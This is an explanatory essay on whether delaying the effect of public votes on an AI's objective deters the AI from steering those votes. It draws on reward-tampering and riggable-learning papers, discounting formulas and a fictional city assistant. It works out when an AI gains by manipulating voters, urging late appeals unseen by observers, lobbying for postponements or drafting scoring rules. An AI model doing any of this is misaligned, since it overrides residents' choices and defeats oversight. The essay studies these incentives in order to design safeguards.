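# Delaying the effect of collective votes on an AI's objective, and how far ahead the AI plans

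## Why an AI might steer the vote that sets its objective

Most AI systems pursue an objective that their developers chose. Some proposals would give part of that choice to the public by having a group of people vote on what the system should pursue. The operator would then change the system's objective to match. Here, an objective is the standard used to score the AI's actions at a given time, and a vote is any collective decision that sets or changes that objective, whether by ballot, survey or assembly. Some developers have already consulted the public on AI behaviour, but these proposals go further because the result directly affects what the system maximizes.

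Some objectives are easier to score well on than others, and an AI that talks with the voters may be able to influence their vote. If so, it could raise its score either by doing the work better or by helping an easier objective win. One possible safeguard is to delay the vote's effect, since a distant benefit should count for less in the AI's planning than a near one. How well this works depends on how far ahead the AI plans.

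### An assistant and its voters

Suppose that a city runs an AI assistant, which residents consult every day about bus times, benefit forms, school places and, now and then, local politics. Every hundred days the residents vote on the assistant's objective. The ballot offers two. Under the accuracy objective, a panel of human checkers marks a sample of each day's answers for correctness. Under the ratings objective, the day's score is the average rating that residents give on the spot. Correct answers are hard to produce and pleasant ones are not, so the assistant averages 6 points a day under accuracy and 10 under ratings. Accuracy is in force at present. (City and numbers are fictional.)

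An assistant could steer the vote even if nobody built it to campaign. When residents ask what the vote is about, it can describe the ratings option a little more warmly. It can also remind the people most likely to favour ratings that the polls close at eight. Either remark could be true and even helpful.

Terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores, help in asking whether such remarks would benefit the system. The system is called an agent. At each time step, here a day, the agent acts and receives a number called the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training shifts the policy towards whatever brings more reward. The horizon, H, is the number of steps of future reward that the agent takes into account. With a horizon of 1, only the reward for the present action counts. With a horizon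 of 200, rewards from well after the city's next vote also count.

Designers usually add a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for every step the reward lies in the future. Take γ = 0.9 and a reward of 10 on each of three days, starting today. The agent values the three together at

10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.9² × 10 = 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1,

and not at 30. If the tens went on for ever, the sum would come to 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, which is what ten undiscounted days would bring. For that reason 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, serves as a rough measure of how many steps ahead a discounting agent gives real weight to. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

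Whether an AI gains by steering the vote also depends on which objective scores the days after the result takes effect. In the city, the objective in force each day scores that day's answers. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls this real-time reward. In the paper's example, an AI system can choose whether to show conspiracy content to a user named Bob. The system loses 100 points the first time, because Bob dislikes the content. But that exposure also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so the system gains 100 points each time it shows him more. Over two steps the loss and the gain cancel. Over three or more, the system scores highest by converting Bob, although at the outset he would have wanted it never to try.

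Carroll and colleagues prove this pattern for a fairly broad class of models with two possible objectives and a one-way switch between them. If the long-run average reward after the switch is higher than the best average available without it, influence is optimal once the horizon is long enough. The city nearly fits this description, with 10 points a day after the switch against 6 without it, but the residents may not change their minds, and a later vote could switch the objective back.

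Not every agent adds up its future reward in this way. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares several designs in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers intend the agent to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the error, and two special tiles let the agent flip the reward settings itself. What the paper calls a standard agent receives its reward at each step from the function in force at that step, so its best policy is to make the function reward both rocks and diamonds and then collect everything.

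An agent that scores the whole future by today's function gains nothing from switching to an easier one tomorrow. It may still gain by keeping today's function in place, since a changed function would redirect its later actions. In the grid world, such an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. In the city, it would campaign for whatever objective was already in force. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if today's function would govern all its later actions. Under certain assumptions, that agent has no reason to influence the function at all, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended. The city's assistant is a standard agent, so its incentive is to steer the vote toward an easier objective.

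### Riggable and uninfluenceable processes

The problem with the vote is an instance of a more general one, which *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines formally. The paper studies agents that learn their objective while already acting on it. Its running example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The child can ask the mother or the father, and the parent's answer, "banker" or "doctor", sets the child's objective. A child with the banker's objective collects a reward of 10 and a child with the doctor's objective collects 1, because the example assumes that reward is easier to earn in banking.

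Suppose that the parents will give the same answer, either banker or doctor, and the child considers the two equally likely. The child can then expect 5.5 from asking either parent, because the answer only reveals something that was already true. Armstrong and colleagues call a process like this uninfluenceable, meaning that the objective the agent ends up with depends only on facts outside its control.

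If the mother is certain to say banker and the father is certain to say doctor, and the child knows this, the child learns nothing by asking. It picks its own objective by picking a parent, and asking the mother is worth 10 while asking the father is worth 1. This process is riggable, meaning that the agent's own behaviour can shift the expected result. Formally, each policy assigns a probability to every complete history (the full record of actions and observations), and the expected result is the average of the objectives those histories lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if this average is the same under every policy, from any point in the history onwards. When the parents agree, the average is half banker and half doctor whatever the child does, but when they disagree, it is all banker if the child asks the mother and all doctor if it asks the father.

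An agent can benefit from rigging even when it is penalized for doing so. Armstrong and colleagues subtract 1 from the child's reward for asking the mother, whichever career follows. The child still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 instead of 1, even though asking her is now the worse choice by both the banker's and the doctor's standards.

They also trained simple agents in a grid version of the story, where each move loses the agent 0.1 points, and found the same kind of waste. When the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the agent learned to visit the mother before collecting the money, for a total of 9.5. Going straight to the money would have scored 9.9 by the banker's standard. When both parents would say doctor, the agent learned to avoid them both. Its objective stayed an even mixture of the two careers until it asked a parent, so it went for the money and scored 4.9.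 Under the objective that either parent would have given it, the same behaviour scored −0.1. Similarly, if the city's assistant does well under the present objective and would do worse under the likely winner, it gains if the vote never takes place.

A process can be unriggable and still be influenceable. If all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the expected result is half banker and half doctor whichever parent the child asks, so the process passes the test for being unriggable. But the choice of parent still decides the outcome whenever the parents disagree. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a blog post that retells the example with a robot in place of the child, suggests that this balance is unstable because it depends on the robot's ignorance. If the robot finds one parent's diary, the odds will probably shift, and one parent will then be the better one to ask.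 An assistant that talks with the voters every day gets a great deal of similar evidence about how they will vote.

A public vote on the objective of an AI already in use is therefore riggable almost by definition. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process which humans can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". *Reward function learning*, another post on the same formalism, explains that this is because the agent's actions affect the feedback people give. The post suggests that designers might accept a little rigging in exchange for other good qualities, and that how to measure and control it is a subject for research.

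According to the same post, an uninfluenceable process is not necessarily a good one. An objective that never changes is uninfluenceable, and so is the rule "learn what the adult wants, and do the opposite". A city that wants its residents to have a real say cannot solve the problem by making the objective permanent.

### Adding a lag

The remaining option is to make rigging less rewarding. The lag, L, is the number of steps between a vote and when its result becomes the objective. Suppose the city adopts a lag of 30 days. If the residents choose ratings on day 100, the checkers keep scoring until day 130, when the extra 4 points a day begin. An assistant with γ = 0.9 gives a reward delayed by 30 days about 4 per cent of the weight it would otherwise have. But swaying the voters lowers its reward immediately, because persuasion takes effort away from answering correctly while accuracy is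 still the objective.

Constitutions use similar delays on people. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, discusses the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, under which a change in congressional pay takes effect only after the next election of representatives. According to Vermeule, the delay works by making legislators uncertain about who will benefit. Legislators who may lose their seats cannot tell whether a rise would go to them or to their replacements, perhaps their rivals at home. The delay therefore makes them especially unlikely to vote for a rise, when they would otherwise be especially likely to vote for an immediate one.

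A legislator with a safe seat has much less doubt about being re-elected, so the amendment should restrain that legislator rather little. An assistant that will probably stay in service for years is in a similar position. The lag can reduce its gain from steering the vote if it values later rewards less, or if the city might replace it or reverse the result before the lag ends. The precedent is encouraging, but the amendment works in large part because legislators are unsure about their future, and an AI may not be.

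Even where a delay reduces what the AI gains from steering a vote, it does not make a riggable vote unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss delays, but their definition still applies to a delayed vote, because it refers only to policies, complete histories and the objectives to which those histories lead, and not to when a result takes effect. Suppose that ratings wins the vote with probability 0.4 if the assistant simply answers questions, and with probability 0.6 if it campaigns. The formalism treats the objective for the whole run as one scoring rule, so the two candidates are "accuracy throughout" and "accuracy until the delay ends, ratings afterwards". The expected rule is a 60/40 mixture of the two if the assistant stays quiet and a 40/60 mixture if it campaigns. Since the expected rule depends on what the assistant does, the vote is riggable.

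If the residents vote the same way whatever the lag, those proportions are the same for a lag of one day and a lag of a thousand days. A longer lag only makes the switch in the second rule happen later. But if the lag is so long that the run ends before the switch, the two rules are identical. The assistant then has nothing to gain by rigging the vote, but the residents' vote also has no effect.

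Time does matter in one respect, which Armstrong and colleagues bring out with an envelope. Tell an agent to maximize the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, and the process is uninfluenceable. Tell it to maximize the reward that will be written there in an hour's time, and the agent can write the note itself. The difference lies in whether the writing comes before or after the agent can reach the envelope. A lag adds a wait between the writing and the opening, and the agent's hour of opportunity stays exactly as long as it was. (A third instruction, to maximize what somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on, is uninfluenceable again. For the city, that would mean the result of a vote without the assistant, which no polling station can count.)

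The wait does affect how much a forged note is worth to the assistant. If a winning objective stays in force for a fixed number of days, each extra day of waiting multiplies the discounted value of those days by γ. With γ below 1, that value shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so the assistant still gains by campaigning whenever the remaining value is larger than what it gives up to campaign.

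## Calculating whether influence still pays after the delay

No published study appears to cover a delayed vote on an AI's objective, so the formulas for the city's assistant apply ordinary discounting to a new case. The closest published results, by Carroll and colleagues, are about influence that takes effect without a delay.

### The net gain from steering a vote

Let c be the reward the agent gives up to steer the vote, all of it on voting day, which counts as step 0. Let Δ (delta) be the extra reward per step from the easier objective once it takes effect. In the city, Δ is 4 points a day. Suppose the assistant spends voting day persuading residents and gets no answers right, so it loses the whole day's score and c is 6. Suppose also that the persuasion is certain to work and that no later vote reverses the result.

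With a lag of L steps, the extra reward begins at step L, where a reward has the weight γᴸ. The next step has the weight γᴸ⁺¹, and so on. Steering therefore adds

Δγᴸ + Δγᴸ⁺¹ + Δγᴸ⁺² + … = γᴸ × Δ/(1 − γ).

Here Δ/(1 − γ) is what steering would be worth with no lag, and the factor γᴸ is the whole effect of the delay. (The sum is finite because γ is below 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the discount factor's functions.) Subtracting the cost leaves the influence incentive, which is the agent's net gain, by its own scoring, from steering the vote instead of leaving it alone:

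net gain = γᴸΔ/(1 − γ) − c.

At γ = 0.9, the switch to ratings would be worth 40 points with no lag. A 30-day lag cuts that to 1.7 points, less than the 6 points the assistant loses by campaigning, so it does better not to campaign. At γ = 0.99, the switch is worth 400 points with no lag and 296 with a 30-day lag, so campaigning gives the assistant a net gain of 290 points.

The formula needs the γ that describes how the agent actually behaves, which may differ from the γ in the training settings. Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, observe that deep reinforcement learning tends to become unstable when the effective horizon is long, which is why designers often lower γ. Their method compensates by learning a substitute reward that leads an agent with a short planning horizon to behave as it should for the original long task. An assistant trained this way could have γ = 0.9 in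 its settings and still treat a distant vote much as a patient agent would.

Some agents also stop counting at a horizon. If the agent takes into account only steps 0 to H − 1, the sum breaks off there, and

net gain = Δ(γᴸ − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) − c if H is greater than L,

net gain = −c if H is L or less.

An agent whose horizon ends before the result takes effect loses points by campaigning and gains nothing. But the horizon does not have to extend far past the lag for campaigning to be worthwhile. At γ = 0.99 and a lag of 30 days, the assistant loses by campaigning if its horizon is 32 days and gains if it is 33, because three days under the ratings objective are enough to make up for the 6 points it loses by campaigning.

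The calculation also depends on what the horizon H is measured from. Carroll and colleagues point out that H can be the length of an episode, after which the run ends, or how far ahead the agent looks when it replans at every step. If episodes have a fixed length, the agent has fewer steps left at each successive vote, so it may steer the early votes and ignore the last one. An agent that always plans the same distance ahead has as much reason to steer a vote in the tenth year as one in the first.

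Steering may also fail. Let p be the amount by which steering raises the probability that the easier objective wins. If ratings wins with probability 0.4 when the assistant stays quiet and 0.6 when it campaigns, p is 0.2. (Using 0.6 would credit the campaign with victories that ratings would have won anyway.) The expected net gain is

pγᴸΔ/(1 − γ) − c.

For the assistant with γ = 0.99 and a lag of 30 days, the expected benefit falls from 296 points to 59, which is still nearly ten times the points it gives up.

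### The break-even lag

The break-even lag is the lag at which steering costs the agent exactly as much as it gains. Setting the net gain to zero gives γᴸ = c(1 − γ)/Δ, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

L = ln[Δ/(c(1 − γ))] / (−ln γ).

If steering succeeds only with probability p, pΔ replaces Δ. If the formula gives a negative number, steering is not worthwhile even with no lag. The table shows the result for an agent that gains 1 point per step from the easier objective and gives up 5 points to steer the vote.

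| Discount factor γ | Value of steering with no lag | Steps of lag that halve the value | Halvings needed to bring the value down to 5 | Break-even lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 1.00 | about 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 4.32 | 298 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 7.64 | 5,296 steps |

The lag must be longer for a more patient agent, for two reasons. The agent has more to gain, so the value must be halved more times, and each halving takes longer. Raising the effective horizon from 10 steps to 100 therefore multiplies the break-even lag by about 45. If a step is a day, the three lags in the table are a week, ten months and fourteen and a half years.

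Mistakes about the cost c matter less than mistakes about the agent's discount factor γ. If c doubles, the discounted benefit can halve one time fewer before it falls below the cost, which at γ = 0.99 shortens the break-even lag from 298 steps to 229. A designer who is wrong about the cost by a factor of two therefore misjudges the lag by about 70 steps. Taking γ to be 0.99 when it is really 0.999 gives an error of about 5,000 steps.

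How many points the agent gives up is partly under its control, however, because it can choose how to influence the vote. Take the city's assistant at γ = 0.99. A day of campaigning that loses it 6 points and raises the chance of a ratings victory by 0.2 has a break-even lag of 258 days. Suppose the assistant could instead add one warm phrase about ratings to an answer it was going to give anyway, losing 0.01 points and raising the chance by 0.001. The phrase has a much smaller effect, but it raises the chance more per point lost, so its break-even lag is 367 days. With a lag of 300 days, the assistant would stop campaigning but still add the phrase. The lag has to be long enough to deter the method that gains the agent the most influence per point lost, out of all those it can find, and this may not be the method its designers had in mind.

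### Agents that do not discount

Without discounting, every step inside the horizon has the same weight, and the net gain is

Δ(H − L) − c

whenever H is greater than L. Each step of lag removes one step of extra reward and does nothing to the rest. With a horizon of 200 days and no lag, campaigning brings the city's assistant a net 794 points. With a lag of 30 days it brings 674, about 15 per cent less. The assistant gains from campaigning at any horizon longer than L + c/Δ, here 31.5 days, so only a lag almost as long as the horizon itself would stop it.

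Some agents maximize their average reward per step over an indefinitely long run, and a finite lag has no effect on them. Suppose the assistant campaigns, earns 6 points a day until the lag ends, and then earns 10 points a day forever. Its average climbs from about 6 towards 10. A longer lag slows the climb, but the limit is 10 whether the lag is 30 days or 30,000.

Carroll and colleagues prove that if a deterministic policy is certain to reach some situation after k steps, its long-run average reward from the start equals its long-run average reward from that situation onwards. The rewards from the first k steps have a fixed total, so their contribution to the average shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. The campaign and the delay together make up these first k steps, so the rewards during them don't affect the long-run average.

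### What Carroll and colleagues prove about long horizons

The lemma is a step towards their main result on horizons, which they state for what they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. A Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and one reward function. The dynamic version has a family of reward functions, and a parameter θ (theta) specifies which one is in force. Its transition rule gives the joint probability of the next state and next θ, given the current state, the current θ and the agent's action.

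In the paper, θ stands for a person's "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how the person evaluates what the system does. In the city, θ would be either accuracy or ratings. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model could be adapted to the changing preferences of a collective, but they do not develop that case or consider delays. A lag is easy to add to the model. The state can hold the result of the last vote and a countdown, and when the countdown reaches zero, the transition rule changes θ to match the result.

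The paper defines influence by comparing the system with one that always takes a "no-operation" action. The natural evolution of θ is how it would develop under that inactive system. A policy influences the reward if it changes the probabilities of that evolution in any way, and there is an incentive for influence if every optimal policy does so.

Unlike the net gain, this gives a yes or no rather than a number of points. It also includes side effects, whereas the net gain covers only what the agent earns by steering. In one of the paper's illustrations, an agent that earns reward only for acting randomly may still happen to shift people's preferences, and that counts. An assistant with no net gain from steering could likewise change the result of a vote by giving its ordinary answers.

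Measuring the incentive against an inactive system is difficult in practice. An inactive assistant in the city would answer nobody, so an assistant that accurately explains the ballot to anyone who asks would count as influencing the vote. A more useful baseline might be the answers the assistant would give if no vote were pending, though somebody would have to work out what those are. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction can be hard to define. In one of their examples, they count a recommender that serves ordinary news as inactive, and call the choice "somewhat arbitrary".

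Their Theorem 1 concerns a one-way switch between two objectives. If the switch raises the agent's long-run average reward, every optimal policy makes the switch once the horizon is long enough. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and no randomness, and that one particular action, taken in a state the agent can reach, triggers the switch.

The proof constructs a policy that beats all the alternatives. This policy takes the shortest route to the state where it can make the switch, makes it, and then collects the higher average. By the lemma, the steps it takes to get there do not lower its long-run average, so that average stays above any non-influencing policy's by some fixed margin, ε (epsilon). When h is large enough, the policy's total lead over h steps is more than ε × h, which outweighs whatever it lost at the beginning.

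With a lag, the reward function changes L steps after the agent's action, so the environment no longer meets the theorem's conditions exactly, but the same argument still works. If the original policy needed k steps to bring about the switch, it now needs k + L, and the lemma applies to an opening stretch of any finite length. A lag therefore raises the horizon at which influence becomes optimal but cannot make it infinite. The theorem does not give the horizon, which depends on the losses and gains in each case and is 32 days for the undiscounted assistant in the city.

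The result also depends on the gain lasting. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues describe an agent that earns 1 point a step if it leaves the reward function alone. If it exerts influence, it earns −10 on each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, losing a point each time. Influence is optimal at horizons from 6 to 15 steps. At 16 steps and beyond, the agent counts enough of the later losses to make influence a mistake. (Their clickbait example, where influence pays only at the shortest horizon, also turns on a later loss.)

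Something similar could happen in the city if residents grew tired of flattering answers and their ratings dropped. A lag would then shift the incentive to longer horizons without removing it. If the appendix's agent had to wait 30 steps for the new reward function and earned its usual 1 point a step while it waited, influence would be optimal at horizons from 36 to 45 steps.

### The conspiracy example with a lag

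A delay works better against some kinds of influence than others, as adding a lag to the example of Bob shows. Bob is a user whom an AI system turns into a conspiracy theorist. Without a lag, the system loses 100 points on the first exposure and gains 100 on each later one. If doing nothing earns 0, influence scores higher than doing nothing from a horizon of 3 steps. Bob returns to his earlier views as soon as the system does nothing for a step, so Theorem 1, which requires an irreversible change, does not apply to him. However, the totals are easy to calculate directly.

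Now suppose, as Carroll and colleagues do not, that each exposure takes L extra steps to affect how Bob scores the system. The system loses 100 points on each of the first L + 1 steps and gains 100 on each step after that. Its total is

−100(L + 1) + 100(H − L − 1) = 100(H − 2L − 2),

which is positive from a horizon of 2L + 3 steps. With a lag of 10 steps, the shortest horizon at which influence pays is 23 steps, and with a lag of 30 it is 63.

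The system cannot get round this by exposing Bob less often. An exposure at step 0 affects only how Bob scores step L + 1, and an exposure at that step affects only step 2L + 2. One exposure loses 100 points, a second merely makes up the loss, and the system needs a third to come out ahead. The third falls on step 2L + 2, so the horizon must be at least 2L + 3 steps long. (The answer would be the same if doing nothing earned 10 points a step, as it does in the paper's parallel example of an AI personal trainer.)

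Each step of lag adds two steps to the required horizon, because the system has to wait for its gain and keep exposing Bob at a loss in the meantime. If one exposure changed Bob permanently, the system could show him the content once, do nothing until the lag ended, and then collect 100 points a step. Influence would then produce a net gain with a horizon of only L + 3 steps.

The gap is much wider for an agent that discounts. At γ = 0.99 and with no cut-off, a lag of 68 steps is enough to make influence not worthwhile if Bob needs constant exposure, but the lag has to be 458 steps if a single exposure has a permanent effect.

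An election is more like the permanent case. Once the polls close, the result stands even if the residents no longer agree with it, and the assistant can go back to answering questions correctly while it waits. A delay therefore protects a vote less than the example of Bob might suggest.

### Votes that recur

What the city has in its favour is that it votes again. Let K be the term of a vote, the number of steps for which its result stays in force. The result of one vote then governs steps L to L + K − 1. Its value to the agent is the value of a permanent switch at step L minus the value of a permanent switch at step L + K:

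γᴸΔ/(1 − γ) − γᴸ⁺ᴷΔ/(1 − γ) = γᴸΔ(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ).

The net gain is this amount, multiplied by p if success is uncertain, minus c.

A term of 100 days makes almost no difference at γ = 0.9, because the assistant already gives hardly any weight to what happens after that. At γ = 0.99, a switch that lasts 100 days is worth 63 per cent as much as a permanent one, and at γ = 0.999 it is worth just under 10 per cent as much. The term therefore reduces the incentive to influence the vote most for patient agents, whom the lag affects least.

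The break-even lag falls proportionally less than the prize does. For the agent in the table, with a gain of 1 point a step and a cost of 5, a term of 100 steps leaves the break-even lag at about 7 steps when γ is 0.9. The same term shortens the lag from 298 steps to 253 when γ is 0.99, and from 5,296 to 2,945 when γ is 0.999.

However patient the agent is, one term is worth at most K × Δ. If the agent must give up more than that to steer a vote, steering leaves it worse off at any lag, including zero. For the agent in the table, this would be true only if votes were held at least every five steps.

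The agent may also steer every vote, losing c points each time. Its net gain is then the net gain from steering a single vote multiplied by 1/(1 − γᴷ). This factor is positive, so steering every vote is worthwhile if steering one is. For an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward, steering every vote adds pΔ − c/K points a step. In the city this comes to 0.8 − 0.06 = 0.74 points a day, and the lag again has no effect on the result.

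All of this assumes that the agent has to start afresh at each vote. A reminder that the polls close at eight probably affects one vote only, but a resident whom the assistant has persuaded that friendly answers matter more than correct ones may vote for ratings again next time. Suppose that steering raises the chance of a ratings victory by p in the first vote, by pq in the next, by pq² in the one after, and so on, where q is a number between 0 and 1. The expected value of steering once is then

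pγᴸΔ(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ) × 1/(1 − qγᴷ).

This equals the value of a single term when q = 0 and the value of a permanent switch, as though the city never voted again, when q = 1. With γ = 0.999, a gain of 1 point per step, a term of 100 steps, no lag and certain success in the first vote, the value rises from 95 points at q = 0 to 174 at q = 0.5, 513 at q = 0.9 and 1,000 at q = 1.

Carroll and colleagues raise a similar doubt about periodically retraining a system on a person's latest preferences. If the system has already shifted those preferences, the person may express the shifted ones again. Holding votes more often restrains the assistant only to the extent that residents' votes are unaffected by its earlier persuasion.

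The assistant may also give up less to steer later votes. Under the accuracy objective, it loses a day of correct answers for each day it spends on persuasion. Under the ratings objective, which it would now gain by keeping, it might lose nothing by adding a few warm words about ratings, because residents would be scoring the conversation on how much they liked it. When c is zero, steering benefits an agent that discounts the future but has no cut-off, for any finite lag.

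## Finding the delay that counts

The lag L in the formulas for the net gain should be the effective lag, which is the shortest time from an action that can still change the result of a vote to a reward that depends on that result. A city's rules give the announced lag, which runs from voting day to the day the objective changes. The effective lag is shorter if the assistant can still alter the result after voting day or profit from it before the objective changes. If nobody can change the result once the polls close, and no reward depends on it until the objective changes, the two lags are equal.

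### A 90-day lag with an appeal

Suppose the city announces a lag of 90 days but lets residents appeal against the result until day 80. On day 0 they narrowly vote to keep accuracy as the objective. If enough of them appeal, ratings will replace accuracy on day 90. The assistant looks 20 days ahead, makes a new plan every day and counts every reward within those 20 days in full. As before, a day of persuasion loses it 6 points, and the ratings objective would bring it 4 extra points a day. Suppose also that one day of persuasion is certain to secure the switch to ratings while residents can still appeal.

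| Day | Days the assistant counts | Days among them after the change | Extra reward from ratings | Net gain from a day of persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 19 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| 71 | 71 to 90 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| 72 | 72 to 91 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 80 | 80 to 99 | 10 | 40 | 34 |
| 81 | 81 to 100 | 11 | none, as appeals have closed | −6 |

The assistant has no reason to campaign on voting day, and anyone watching it that week would find nothing wrong. From day 72 until appeals close, it gains by urging residents to appeal. On day 80 the new objective is 10 days from taking effect, so the effective lag is 10 days. A horizon of 20 days is shorter than the announced lag but longer than the effective one, so the cut-off does not protect the vote. Even if a day of persuasion raised the chance of a successful appeal by only 0.2, the assistant would still come out 2 points ahead on day 80.

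The same thing happens to an agent that discounts and has no cut-off. At γ = 0.9, a permanent switch to ratings on day 90 is worth 0.003 points to the assistant on day 0 and 13.9 points on day 80.

A late opportunity can matter even when it offers little influence. Suppose campaigning before the vote raises the chance of a ratings victory by 0.2, and campaigning on the last day for appeals raises it by only 0.02. At γ = 0.9, the late campaign is worth more than 400 times as much to the assistant as the early one, before subtracting what the assistant gives up to run each. At γ = 0.99, the early campaign is worth over four times as much as the late one. Late opportunities therefore do the most damage with impatient agents, the ones a lag should restrain best.

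Cities have good reasons to allow appeals, since a count can be wrong. The simplest repair is to start the 90 days when appeals close, which moves the change to day 170. (A confirmation vote held shortly before the change would shorten the effective lag just as an appeal does.)

### Other ways to shorten the lag

Most operators will want the power to stop or postpone an update that turns out to be faulty. Suppose the ratings objective is in force and the residents have voted to switch to accuracy, so the assistant stands to lose 4 points a day from day 90. On day 89 it can no longer affect the vote, but it can warn the operator that the human checkers aren't ready. If the operator then postpones the change by 30 days, the assistant keeps 120 points, and the first of them arrive the next day, so the effective lag is one day. At γ = 0.9 the postponement is worth about 34 points, against almost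 nothing for influencing the original vote. The city can hardly ignore the warning, because it may be true.

Officials also have to turn the result into a scoring rule. If ratings wins, they must decide whether an unrated conversation counts as zero or drops out of the average, and whether the question on the rating screen is "Was this correct?" or "Were you satisfied?". These choices could easily be worth a point or two a day to the assistant. If the officials ask the assistant to draft the rule, it can change what the residents' decision means in practice without changing any votes.

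A language model usually gets its objective from training data, which can be example answers, preferences between answers, or scores from a grader that may itself be a model. Whoever writes this material settles many questions that the ballot left open. An assistant that drafts the examples can affect the result until the last batch is ready, perhaps a few days before training starts. If the operator keeps collecting data after the change, the effective lag can fall to zero.

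The effective lag can also be shorter than the announced one if people act on the result early. At γ = 0.9 and with an announced lag of 30 days, the switch to ratings was worth only 1.7 points, too little to make campaigning worthwhile. Suppose that the checkers, knowing that ratings has won, relax a little and award 1 extra point a day from the day after the vote until the switch. Those early points are worth 8.6 to the assistant on voting day. With the switch, the total is 10.3, enough to make campaigning worthwhile.

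The operator can also shorten the agent's wait by preparing early. If it wants a new version ready on day 90, it may begin training with the new scores on day 60, and an agent that counts those scores as its own reward then waits 30 days less. The delay that counts ends when the agent receives its first reward under the new objective, even if the public sees no change until much later.

### Steps and days

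After finding the effective lag in days, a designer must still convert it to the unit the discount factor uses. In the city example, a step is a day, but a real system's step may be a conversation, a message or a fragment of a word. If the agent takes n steps a day, a discount factor of γ per step equals γⁿ per day.

If γ is 0.999 per step and the assistant takes 1,000 steps a day, a one-day delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A 30-day delay is 30,000 steps and multiplies the weight by about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴. If γ is instead 0.999 per day, the same 30-day delay multiplies it by 0.999³⁰, or about 0.97.

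The unit also affects how much the assistant stands to gain. With γ = 0.999 per day, a permanent switch that brings 4 extra points a day is worth 4,000 points with no lag. With 1,000 steps a day, the same 4 points come to 0.004 a step, and at γ = 0.999 per step the switch is worth only 4 points in total. The real time covered by a break-even lag also depends on the unit. The 5,296 steps calculated earlier for a patient agent take fourteen and a half years at one step a day, but a little over five days at 1,000 steps a day.

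However, heavy discounting per step does not make up for a gap in the rules. If the assistant can get the change postponed the day before it is due, the effective lag is still one day, and 37 per cent of the gain remains even at 1,000 steps a day.

When a step is one answered question, the number of steps in the lag depends on how many questions residents ask. If residents go on holiday and ask only 100 questions a day, 30 days contain 3,000 steps, and about 5 per cent of the gain remains. The announced lag is still 30 days, but it protects the vote far less than in a busy month. The city could set the lag in steps instead, but then residents would not know the date their decision takes effect.

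### From OpenAI's survey to its models

No developer appears to have let a public vote directly set a model's objective. The closest cases are advisory consultations, in which companies asked for views and then decided what to do with them. Drafting, review and training caused delays, but nobody designed those delays as safeguards. These cases still show where an effective lag would begin and end in practice.

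The best documented case concerns the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people in 19 countries. Without reading the Spec, participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. The prompts were mostly on matters where people disagree about the ideal answer. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, the "Model Spec Ranker", rank the same answers by the text of the Spec. On average, participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

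OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed changes to the Spec and used the ranker to select those that brought its rankings closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher wrote the proposals, and a reasoning model judged whether the participants' written reasons supported them. OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy and product plans. The company adopted some, deferred some and set the rest aside. It did not check the final proposals with the participants.

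The published dates cover only the middle of this process:

- **Survey:** OpenAI does not appear to have published the dates. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, report that the prompts covered principles from the February 2025 version of the Spec, so the survey probably took place between February and August 2025. Pilot studies with around 1,000 people had already informed parts of that version, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).
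- **Results:** OpenAI published them on 27 August 2025 and promised the adopted changes for the next release of the Spec.
- **Model Spec:** The new version followed on 12 September, 16 days later. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list improvements based on the collective alignment process among its changes.
- **Trained model:** OpenAI does not appear to have named the first model that it trained on those changes.

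If this had been a binding vote, counting the delay from the survey would have overstated the protection. AI models wrote the answers that participants ranked, compared the rankings with the Spec, and drafted or assessed the proposed changes. OpenAI warns that the automated proposals can vary with the model that does the ranking. There is no sign that any of these models tried to steer the outcome. But a model with a reason to do so could still have done so well after the last participant had finished, and the effective delay would have started no earlier than its last opportunity.

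Two honest interpreters could also extract rather different objectives from the same survey data. Hitzig and colleagues used the participants' answers to build a dataset of criteria for judging responses. The full version has about 15 criteria per prompt, some of them contradictory. For a shorter version, language models and human reviewers merged and pruned these to at most four, a process that the team says often favours the dominant views among the participants. In a follow-up study with 982 people, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring response only a little over 60 per cent of the time. The dataset is public, so a developer could train a model on it without waiting for a change to the Spec.

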